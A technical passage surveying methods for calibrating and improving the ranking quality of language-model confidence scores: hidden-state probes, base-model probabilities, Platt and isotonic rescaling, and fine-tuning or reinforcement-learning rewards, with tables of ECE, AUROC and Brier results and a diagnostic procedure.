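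To use it, a researcher trains a small classifier, or probe, on answers of known correctness. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common linear form,

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of a prompt that asks for a confidence, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each layer. A cheaper version needs no optimization. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), $w$ is simply the difference between the mean hidden states of two groups of answers, computed from fifty labeled examples.

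Probes have not clearly beaten good output scores. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared both on the same attempts at programming problems. For DiffuCoder, which writes code by filling in masked tokens over several passes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for a score based on how concentrated the token probabilities were. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.703 for the answer's log-probability. These results are consistent with the information argument, because a probe fitted on limited data can perform below its best possible level, and the log-probability covers every token of the answer while a probe may read only one position.

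In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes had the best ECE and Brier score before recalibration. After Platt scaling, the output scores caught up on ECE, but a linear probe still had the best Brier score, slightly ahead of one of the output scores. This small gap is probably due to the probe's better ranking, since rescaling removed the calibration error in the output scores.

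A probe's AUROC may also come from recognizing hard questions rather than wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this against a baseline that included question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, the hidden states added little to that baseline across questions. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. Such a probe would add little to a review queue whose other signals already reflect difficulty, but could help choose among several answers to one question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) provides another demanding baseline, a classifier that uses only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracks and how long its sentences are.

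### The base model's probability

The tuned model's answer can also be scored by its base model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, feed the question and the tuned model's answer to the base model and average the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens:

$$c_b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{base}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This needs no graded answers, but it requires keeping a second model in memory. Their lighter version trains a linear map $Wh + b$ to approximate the base model's final hidden state from the tuned model's, then applies the base model's output layer. Training minimizes the squared distance between the approximated and actual base-model states, and it also needs no labels. At run time, this version requires only one matrix multiplication and the output layer.

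The next table shows Brier scores with ECE in parentheses for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of three open models. Temperature scaling used graded answers. Tan and colleagues ran DACA, the label-free version of temperature scaling described earlier, only on the multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU.

| Model and benchmark | Own token probability | Temperature scaling | DACA | Base model | Linear map |
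|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 0.215 (0.107) | 0.202 (0.031) | 0.180 (0.047) | 0.147 (0.038) | 0.150 (0.034) |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 0.261 (0.257) | 0.235 (0.226) | 0.162 (0.070) | 0.147 (0.039) | 0.166 (0.089) |
| OLMo 2, MMLU | 0.276 (0.247) | 0.228 (0.171) | 0.190 (0.056) | 0.172 (0.047) | 0.177 (0.053) |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 0.209 (0.173) | 0.170 (0.023) | | 0.172 (0.031) | 0.185 (0.039) |
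| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.312 (0.341) | 0.185 (0.090) | | 0.179 (0.112) | 0.192 (0.139) |
| OLMo 2, TriviaQA | 0.247 (0.212) | 0.194 (0.029) | | 0.195 (0.027) | 0.197 (0.031) |

On MMLU, the base model's probability seems to rank answers better than the tuned model's own. For Llama, temperature scaling and the base model have similar ECEs, but their Brier scores are 0.202 and 0.147, respectively. Because the answers are the same and both calibration errors are small, most of that gap must come from refinement. DACA is a fairer comparison than temperature scaling because, like normalizing, it probably benefits from working on the answer options alone. The base model's lead over DACA is smaller, at 0.015 to 0.033.

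On TriviaQA, however, the base model's Brier scores are within 0.006 of those from temperature scaling, so it appears to add little information there. It was also badly calibrated on harder open questions. For Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its ECE was 0.246, compared with 0.046 for temperature scaling. A team with graded answers would do better to recalibrate the base model's probability and treat it as one more signal.

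### Was the information lost or only hidden?

If tuning makes the output score worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, the information may still be in the hidden states, where a probe can recover it, or it may be gone, in which case only further training or an outside source can help. A direct test would be to measure the AUROC of the output score and of a probe on the same answers, before and after tuning. Xie and colleagues' DPO run would be a good candidate, since the AUROC of its self-evaluation confidence on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.629. If a probe on the tuned model still scored near 0.77, the information would still be in the hidden states.

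The evidence so far is indirect, and the best of it comes from the linear map in the table above, which uses only the tuned model's final hidden state. For Llama and OLMo 2 on MMLU, the map reached lower Brier scores than DACA at a similar ECE, so the hidden state seems to hold some ranking information that the output layer doesn't pass on. But for Qwen2.5, the map did slightly worse than DACA, and on TriviaQA it never beat temperature scaling.

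Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models state overconfident numbers because they fail to read out a signal they already have. They fitted a linear probe to predict how often the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. The probe's score separated right from wrong answers by 1.88 standard deviations, which would be an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups were normal with equal spread. A second probe predicted the stated confidence, and its weight vector was nearly perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

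This finding supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because probes with perpendicular weights can still give related scores. The covariance between the scores $w_1^\top h$ and $w_2^\top h$ is $w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and it can be large even if $w_1^\top w_2 = 0$. The two probes also used hidden states from different prompts, one that asked only for an answer and one that asked only for a confidence.

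Their evidence about tuned models concerns stated confidence. They computed the direction along which the base model's stated confidence varies and added multiples of it to the hidden states of the instruction-tuned version. The average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved from 87.8% down to 11.4% or up to 95.8%, depending on the sign and size of the multiple. The direction for stated confidence therefore survives tuning, at least in part, but this doesn't show whether the direction that tracks correctness does.

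*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) comes closer to testing whether post-training hides information or loses it. The direction that represents truthfulness was highly similar in base and post-trained models, and interventions based on it transferred between them. Entropy neurons, which are thought to regulate how spread out the output distribution is, could not explain the differences in confidence. Together with the linear map, these results make it more likely that the information is generally hidden rather than lost. A preserved truthfulness direction is still weaker evidence than an AUROC on the model's own answers.

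Tuning also doesn't always damage the ranking. Tao and colleagues compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and found that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC for the token probability, the stated number and the hedging score. The result covers only one model family, and base models are worse at following the answer format that the comparison relied on. Still, a team should measure the damage before trying to work around it.

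### Recalibrating a combination

Combining confidence signals improves the ranking of answers but usually leaves the combined score miscalibrated. Suppose half of all answers are right and two calibrated signals both give an answer a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the signals are independent given whether the answer is right, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If one signal is a copy of the other, the probability is still 0.8. Averaging the signals gives 0.8 in both cases and adding their log-odds gives 0.94 in both, so each rule is wrong in one case. Fitting an order-preserving map to the combined score corrects its calibration without changing the ranking.

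The map needs answers that weren't used to fit the combination. A linear probe with several thousand weights can separate a thousand graded answers perfectly even if the grades are random, so its confidences on those answers are little guide to how it will do on new ones. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* was already calibrated on held-out problems before any temperature scaling, so recalibration isn't always necessary, but checking requires held-out answers.

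Yeh and colleagues recalibrated each of their three signals with several maps. Platt scaling, fitted on 30% of each dataset, lowered the calibration error of the hedging score from 0.280 to 0.109, of the token probability from 0.262 to 0.085 and of agreement from 0.267 to 0.060. Temperature scaling did worst for all three, with errors of 0.127, 0.102 and 0.080, presumably because it can't move scores across 0.5.

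They also fitted the Platt map on one dataset and applied it to another. A language model then rewrote each answer with hedges that matched the recalibrated score, and the judging models rated the rewritten answers. The table gives the calibration error of these answers when agreement was the signal, calculated from their published changes.

| Platt map fitted on | Error on SQuAD 2.0 | Error on TruthfulQA |
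|---|---|---|
| No map, original answers | 0.316 | 0.369 |
| MMLU | 0.219 | 0.245 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.131 | 0.186 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.136 | 0.203 |

Maps carried over well between SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, where agreement was too high by an average of 0.326 on both. On MMLU it was too high by only 0.177, so the MMLU map corrected too little for the other two datasets. Yeh and colleagues also report that maps from other datasets sometimes work better on MMLU than its own map, but that comparison isn't reliable. Their percentages and absolute changes imply a starting error of about 0.21 in one case and 0.33 in the other, so the two results can't have the same baseline.

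An outdated calibration map doesn't change how a single signal ranks answers. A combination of signals can rank answers worse on new data, because its weights reflect how informative each signal was on the old data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement is nearly useless on GSM8K but has an AUROC of 0.880 on AIME problems, so weights fitted on AIME would rely on it too much on GSM8K. An equal-weight sum of two signals carries little of this risk because its weights aren't fitted. The risk is greater for a probe, which has thousands of fitted weights. *Correctness Is a Direction* describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on qualitatively different ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that truthfulness signals in hidden states generalize poorly across datasets.

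Further training can also shift a model's confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured confidence in BART and Llama 3.1 before and after supervised fine-tuning. Scores based on token probabilities tended to drift toward overconfidence, and those based on agreement between samples toward underconfidence. A team that combined the two kinds of score before such an update therefore has to refit both the weights and the calibration map.

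## Training that restores the ranking

Further training changes the model that produces the confidence scores, so it can improve how they rank answers. Remapping the scores cannot do this, and extra signals can do it only by adding computation to every answer. Training improves the ranking only if the objective rewards the model for scoring right answers above wrong ones. Several objectives that researchers have used to repair confidence mainly reward a better scale.

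### What each objective rewards

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions. It gets 50% of the hard ones and 70% of the easy ones right, and nothing else predicts its mistakes. Training could reward a low ECE, a low Brier score or good selective prediction (an error rate that drops quickly when the model keeps only its most confident answers).

For selective prediction, Luo, Wu and colleagues built a reward from AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. They sort $N$ answers from least to most confident and give the answer at position $r$ the weight

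$$\alpha_r = H_N - H_{N-r}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

AURC is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by $N$. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the wrong answers are at positions 8, 5, 3 and 1 from the bottom. Their weights add up to 2.51, so AURC is 0.251, or 1 minus the accuracy curve's average of 0.749. The reward is $+\alpha_r$ for a right answer and $-\alpha_r$ for a wrong one, and tied answers share their average weight.

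The table applies the three measures to four ways of scoring the hard and easy questions.

| Confidence, hard | Confidence, easy | ECE | Brier score | Average selection reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.341 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

ECE is zero in both the second and third rows, so a penalty on ECE doesn't train the model to separate the two kinds of question. Separating them improves the Brier score, through its resolution term, but only by 0.01. Lowering every confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 improves it by 0.1225, more than 90% of the possible improvement. Separating the questions would improve the score by 0.16 if the model were instead right on 20% of the hard ones and all of the easy ones. The selection reward depends only on the order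 of the confidences, so it is the same in the last two rows even though one of them is badly calibrated.

A penalty on calibration error can ruin a model's accuracy. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such a penalty alone in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on four-option questions fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

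### Fine-tuning on graded answers

The clearest improvement in ranking comes from supervised fine-tuning on answers known to be right or wrong. Xie and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which they also trained further with GRPO and DPO. For the four classification tasks, they used the datasets' labels. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they sampled answers from the model and kept the first correct one. They then made self-evaluation examples from a mix of the model's right and wrong answers, each followed by "Is this answer correct?" and the true reply, "Yes" or "No". Training ran for 1,600 steps of 32 examples.

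The fine-tuning loss on a self-evaluation example is the cross-entropy of the "Yes" or "No". This is a proper scoring rule for the confidence score, so it rewards both a correct scale and a good ranking. In the GRPO run, the model earned 1 when its "Yes" or "No" was correct and 0 otherwise, so "Yes" was always the best reply for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Both runs used the same labels, but only the fine-tuning loss rewarded intermediate confidence scores.

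| Task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.817 | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.196 | 0.014 | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| AG News | 0.750 | 0.842 | 0.132 | 0.022 | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.182 | 0.040 | 79.6% | 91.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 92.5% | 94.6% |
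| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.255 | 0.050 | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.158 | 0.066 | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Average | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.163 | 0.034 | 78.2% | 82.0% |

AUROC rose on every task. On the same data, GRPO ended at an average of 0.809 and DPO at 0.785.

On datasets where accuracy also rose, part of the AUROC gain could come from the model making different mistakes. TriviaQA is the better test because accuracy fell slightly there. Before fine-tuning, the least confident tenth of the answers were right 16.5% of the time and the most confident tenth 94.3%. Afterwards, those figures were 5.3% and 97.6%, so the score separated right from wrong answers more sharply at both ends. The sudden jump in confidence described earlier also disappeared, and average confidence rose gradually across the ten groups, from 0.12 to 0.94.

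The practical gain on GSM8K can be calculated from the published groups. A reviewer who checked the least confident tenth of the solutions would catch 32% of the original model's mistakes and 59% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model also makes fewer mistakes.

Accuracy fell only slightly, by 1.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.5 with documents, but the effect depended heavily on the training text. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but it rose to 94.6% when they used the model's own correct solutions. They attribute this to reasoning style, since the supplied solutions replace a style that already suited the model.

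Xie and colleagues recommend a short phase of this training after reinforcement learning as general practice. Their evidence comes from one small model, tested on the same seven benchmarks that supplied its training data. They did not test whether the ranking improves on other kinds of questions, or whether people still like the model's replies as much.

### Fine-tuning on answer letters

Xiao and colleagues tested both transfer and preference scores, but they did not measure ranking. They started with four models: versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral tuned with DPO, and Vicuna-7B, which they describe as tuned with RLHF. They attribute the models' overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model favors one reply more strongly than the human raters did and then also favors one answer letter too strongly on multiple-choice questions.

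Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA and minimizes the cross-entropy of the correct answer letter. Despite its name, the version they report has no calibration term, because adding one made little difference. Cross-entropy on the letters is a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities, so CFT has the same kind of objective as the method of Xie and colleagues.

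A second version, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the words of the question and adds a calibration penalty. The penalty sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and pulls the probability of every chosen option toward its bin's accuracy. This resembles histogram binning, except that training writes the result into the model's weights. Because all answers in a bin have the same target, the penalty encourages calibration but doesn't train the model to rank answers within a bin.

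The table shows results on 2,000 held-out questions from the same three sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
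| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. But temperature scaling had the better class-wise ECE, which is computed from the probabilities of all four letters, for every model on these questions. On ARC-Challenge, which supplied no training questions, temperature scaling had a lower ordinary ECE than CFT for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033), and the two were nearly equal for Llama. CFT had a clearly lower ECE for the other two models, especially OLMo 2 (0.023 against 0.116).

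These figures don't show whether CFT improved the ranking. Xiao and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the Brier score, and the accuracy of the trained models also changed. The objective makes a better ranking plausible, and similar training by Xie and colleagues did improve AUROC, but a better temperature alone would also improve ECE.

RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on held-out questions from its training pool, but on ARC-Challenge its accuracy was within about 1.4 points of plain CFT's. The gain therefore probably reflects familiarity with that pool of questions more than better general knowledge.

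CFT did not noticeably undo the preference tuning. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies against those of a reference model, the four models' win rates against GPT-4o changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points after CFT. In direct comparisons with the DPO or RLHF versions, the CFT versions' win rates were 51.7% for Llama, 46.5% for Vicuna, 62.5% for OLMo 2 and 47.0% for Mistral.

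Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated once its accuracy passes a threshold, which they define as the accuracy of the best model with zero ECE. They use this to explain RCFT's higher ECE. However, their theorems assume a model that can represent any distribution, and such a model can have zero ordinary ECE however accurate it is. If it is right on 85% of questions, it can give its chosen option a probability of 0.85 every time and split the other 0.15 among the rest, which gives zero ECE without changing its answers. RCFT's remaining error may instead come from its training. Fitting a temperature to the RCFT models would help check this, but Xiao and colleagues do not report doing so.

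### Rewarding an honest stated confidence

Developers can also change the reward during reinforcement learning, when the overconfidence develops. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which Xie and colleagues cite for calibrating the reward in RLHF. Changing the reward could improve the ranking because, as in the earlier model of sharpening, even a small bonus for a confident tone can lift an answer above others that are more likely to be right. But removing the bonus doesn't by itself reward the model for stating its actual chance of being right.

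Damani, Puri and colleagues added such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With $y = 1$ for a right answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one and a stated confidence $s$, the reward is

$$R = y - (s - y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $\eta$ of being right, the expected reward is $\eta^2 - (s-\eta)^2$. The best stated confidence is $s = \eta$, and the model still gets a higher reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* cites reductions in calibration error of up to 90% on tasks like those used in training, and a finding that ordinary reinforcement learning, without the penalty, made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks.

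Luo, Wu and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for correctness alone and with their own selection reward, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR). They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and state a confidence. Some runs used a modified version of HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both paragraphs may be missing, so some questions are far harder than others. The other runs used BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems.

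| Training data | Reward | ECE, similar tasks | AURC, similar tasks | Accuracy, most confident 10% | AURC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | none (base model) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| | correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
| | correctness and Brier penalty | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| | selection | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 |
| BigMath | none (base model) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 58.9% | 0.49 |
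| | correctness | 0.25 | 0.28 | 72.2% | 0.53 |
| | correctness and Brier penalty | 0.12 | 0.26 | 76.7% | 0.47 |
| | selection | 0.18 | 0.24 | 78.8% | 0.45 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on the HotPotQA tasks but improved AURC much less than the selection reward did. On the modified HotPotQA questions alone, ECE was 0.03, but the most confident tenth of the answers were right 48.0% of the time and the most confident half 47.2%. The confidence was well calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like the constant score of 0.60 in the example above. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a similar reward lowered ECE without raising AUROC.

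If the model learned to state $\eta$ exactly, its confidences would be calibrated and would also rank the answers as well as possible. The training seems to have stopped after the larger and easier gain, which a model can get by lowering all its confidences together.

### Rewarding the position in the ranking

Luo, Wu and colleagues report no AUROC for the selection reward, and AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking. Two findings suggest that the ranking did improve. When the models answered every question, the selection-trained model made about as many mistakes as the others, or slightly more, so its lower AURC must come from better ranking. They also compared the models' confidence on questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. The selection-trained model's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and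 0.39 after the Brier penalty and 1.00 and 0.98 after the correctness reward.

A difference in average confidence doesn't measure ranking, because halving every score halves the difference without changing the order. But the accuracies at different coverages are consistent with that difference. On the modified HotPotQA questions, the selection-trained model was right on 76.0% of the most confident tenth of its answers and 55.2% of the most confident half.

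The reward has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. An answer with probability $\eta$ of being right, placed at position $r$, earns on average

$$(2\eta - 1)\,\alpha_r$$

When $\eta$ is above one half, the expected reward always increases with $r$, so an answer with a 55% chance of being right earns the most at the top of the ranking, just like one with a 95% chance. The batch as a whole would score best if the model sorted its answers by $\eta$, but the training update for each answer uses only that answer's own reward and leaves out its effect on the ranks of the others. In the limit, this reward would teach the model to use two confidence values, a high one for answers that are more likely right than wrong and a low one for the rest.

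The tested models did not go that far. On the medical questions of MedQA, only 3% of answers had a stated confidence of 1.0. The same incentive may still explain why ECE stayed at 0.24 on HotPotQA. That error is at least partly one of scale, so Platt scaling should reduce it without harming the ranking, though Luo, Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Their own tests with other confidence scores are the strongest evidence against training first. They retrained the Brier and selection models on HotPotQA using either token probability or agreement between sampled answers in place of the stated confidence. They did not retrain the correctness model, since its reward doesn't involve confidence. The table gives AURC on the HotPotQA tasks.

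| Reward | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement among 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Selection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

With agreement as the score, the correctness model reached 0.37, better than the 0.44 for the selection-trained model's stated confidence. A team that can generate eight answers per question would gain more from sampling than from this training. The selection reward is more useful when every answer has to come from a single pass. Training with any of the three rewards takes about 60 hours on four H100 processors.

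The gains held across random seeds but not on every task. Over five seeds with a little sampling noise, AURC on the HotPotQA tasks averaged 0.478 for the selection reward, 0.509 for the Brier penalty and 0.537 for correctness, with standard deviations of about 0.01. On other tasks the selection reward was best on average, but the untrained base model did better on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA (0.55 against 0.58) and slightly better on CommonsenseQA.

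On MedQA, the correctness model never reached the target of 75% accuracy. On the test questions they answered, the selection-trained model reached 78.9% and the model trained with the Brier penalty reached 72.2%. Luo, Wu and colleagues describe the difference as large, but both models declined at least 97% of the questions, so the groups are tiny. Judging from the published percentages, the selection-trained model got 30 of 38 answers right and the Brier-trained model got 13 of 18. One more right answer among those 18 would have put the Brier-trained model above the target.

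These experiments began with base models, so they don't show whether either reward can repair a model after preference tuning. They also give no preference scores.

### Copying a better signal into the stated confidence

All the methods so far require correctness labels. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* introduces SECL, which instead uses the model's own self-evaluation as the training target and adapts the model while it is in use. The goal is to make the model's stated confidence as good as the self-evaluation it already gives when asked.

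The target compares the model's answer with several alternatives. SECL asks the model whether each one is true and turns the resulting probabilities into a single confidence. If $P(a)$ is the probability of "True" for the model's answer $a$ and $d_1, \dots, d_K$ are the alternatives, then

$$c^* = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the comparison separates the candidates. This corrects for models that tend to say "True" to anything. The stated confidence $c$ then moves a short way toward the target, with a new goal of

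$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c,\, -0.15,\, 0.15)$$

where the clip function limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction. If the model states 0.90 and the self-evaluation gives 0.30, the goal is 0.825. Training minimizes the squared distance to this goal by adjusting about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's parameters. To save computation, SECL trains only for bursts of 50 questions after a change in the model's output entropy suggests that the kind of question has changed, and it skips questions on which the two confidences already roughly agree.

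The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would get if it reported the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, for every question.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the target | Brier score after | Constant score |
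|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

Calibration improved for all four models, and accuracy changed by less than one point. The ranking improved only for Llama 3.2-3B and got worse for the other three. In every case it stayed well below that of the self-evaluation signal SECL was copying. For Gemma and Phi, the adapted confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence would have. The models learned the average level of the target much better than its order. This fits the example at the start of this section, where most of the squared error came from the scale.

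Much of SECL's overall gain for Llama 3.2-3B probably came from weakening a misleading signal. On TruthfulQA, the model's original stated confidence tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.301. SECL raised this to 0.454, which is still below chance, while reversing the original score would have given 0.699. On MMLU, the model's AUROC fell from 0.601 to 0.549.

The researchers compared SECL with temperature and Platt scaling, both fitted on graded answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, the fitted temperature was 17.6, which put all stated confidences between 0.44 and 0.56. ECE fell to 0.047, slightly lower than SECL's 0.050, and AUROC was 0.504. Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.021 with an AUROC of 0.481. The paper presents such losses of AUROC as an unavoidable result of recalibrating overconfident models, but an order-preserving map can't lower AUROC. The likely cause is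 that the researchers fitted each map five times on different parts of the data and pooled the results, so two answers could pass through different maps. Because the score was so close to chance, some of the Platt fits may also have had a negative slope.

A better use of graded answers would be to rescale the self-evaluation signal itself. With a fitted temperature, the signal's ECE was 0.029 for Llama 3.2-3B, 0.037 for Gemma and 0.059 for Phi, all lower than SECL's, and its AUROC was 0.692, 0.647 and 0.664 respectively. For Llama 3.1-8B, the signal's ECE was higher than SECL's (0.108 against 0.083), but its AUROC was also much higher. The signal takes about six passes through the model per question, whereas SECL averages 1.8 to 4.6.

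Rescaling also improves calibration after the training. A temperature fitted to SECL's output lowered ECE from 0.056 to 0.011 for Gemma and from 0.083 to 0.062 for Llama 3.1-8B, while AUROC barely changed. In these runs, the ranking was still not good after both training and rescaling.

SECL also depends more on graded answers than the paper claims. The researchers chose $\tau$ separately for each model in exploratory runs, and each chosen value has the lowest ECE of the five listed. Computing ECE requires knowing which answers are right. For Qwen2.5-3B, no value of $\tau$ made the self-evaluation signal better calibrated than the stated confidence, so the signal was not a useful training target.

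Training on a poor target can make calibration worse. Replacing the self-evaluation signal with agreement among ten samples raised ECE to 0.432, two and a half times that of the untrained model. The order of topics also mattered. Reversing the order of the four datasets raised ECE from 0.083 to 0.189 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.056 to 0.149 for Gemma. A team that adapts a model this way would have to keep grading some of the model's answers to know whether the latest updates had helped.

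## How to tell which repair a model needs

The quickest repair is to rescale the model's confidence, and the slowest can take days of training. With one set of graded answers, a team can usually find the quickest repair that will work, provided it rules out the simple causes first.

### The measurements in order

The team chooses one prompt, one grading rule and one confidence score, then randomly splits the graded answers into a fitting half and a test half. It fits every map and predictor on the fitting half and calculates all results on the test half.

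| Measurement | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and AUROC of the raw score | both good enough for the task | none |
| The same after Platt scaling or isotonic regression | ECE falls, and the ranking was already good enough | rescaling alone |
| AUROC inside each topic and pooled, before and after fitting a separate map for each topic | separate maps raise the pooled AUROC | a correction for each topic |
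| Brier score and AUROC of a small predictor of correctness that also sees other signals | it beats the recalibrated score | a combined score from the unchanged model |
| The same predictor with information from outside the model | only the outside information helps | further training, or using that information at run time |
| All of the above | nothing helps | human review, or a lower target |

No single AUROC value is good enough for every use, so the team should also measure what its decision depends on, such as accuracy on the half of the answers the model is most confident in.

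Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins of 200 answers and an accuracy near 60%, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance. Wide bins can also hide large errors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application to Explore Model* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier whose confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.02 in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Most predictions in that bin had a confidence above 0.98, but those between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time.

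### An invented model

Suppose a tuned model answers 2,000 test questions, half about history and half about law, and always states one of three confidences. The team will keep half of the answers and needs 75% of those to be correct. The figures are invented, and the half of the data used for fitting has the same proportions, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results.

| Topic | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
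|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.99 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| History | 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| History | 0.90 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Law | 0.99 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Law | 0.95 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Law | 0.90 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The mean confidence is 0.949 and the accuracy is 60%, so ECE is 0.349. The pooled AUROC is 0.598, and 66.9% of the most confident half of the answers are right. Isotonic regression replaces each of the three stated confidence values with its observed accuracy (0.686, 0.629 and 0.467). This reduces ECE to zero but doesn't change the ranking, so the most confident half is still 66.9% right.

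The score ranks answers better within each topic than overall, with an AUROC of 0.666 for history and 0.665 for law. The model assigns 0.99 confidence to half of its law answers but only a fifth of its history answers, although it is much less accurate on law. The single map hides this difference, leaving scores too low by an average of 0.165 on history and too high by the same amount on law. Using a separate map for each topic raises the pooled AUROC to 0.722 and the accuracy of the most confident half of answers to 74.0%.

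The new AUROC is higher than the AUROC for either topic because history is also easier. Mixing easy and hard questions can make any score look better than it is. If the model gave every history answer 0.74 and every law answer 0.46, its pooled AUROC would be 0.646, higher than the original score's, although its scores could not rank any two answers on the same topic.

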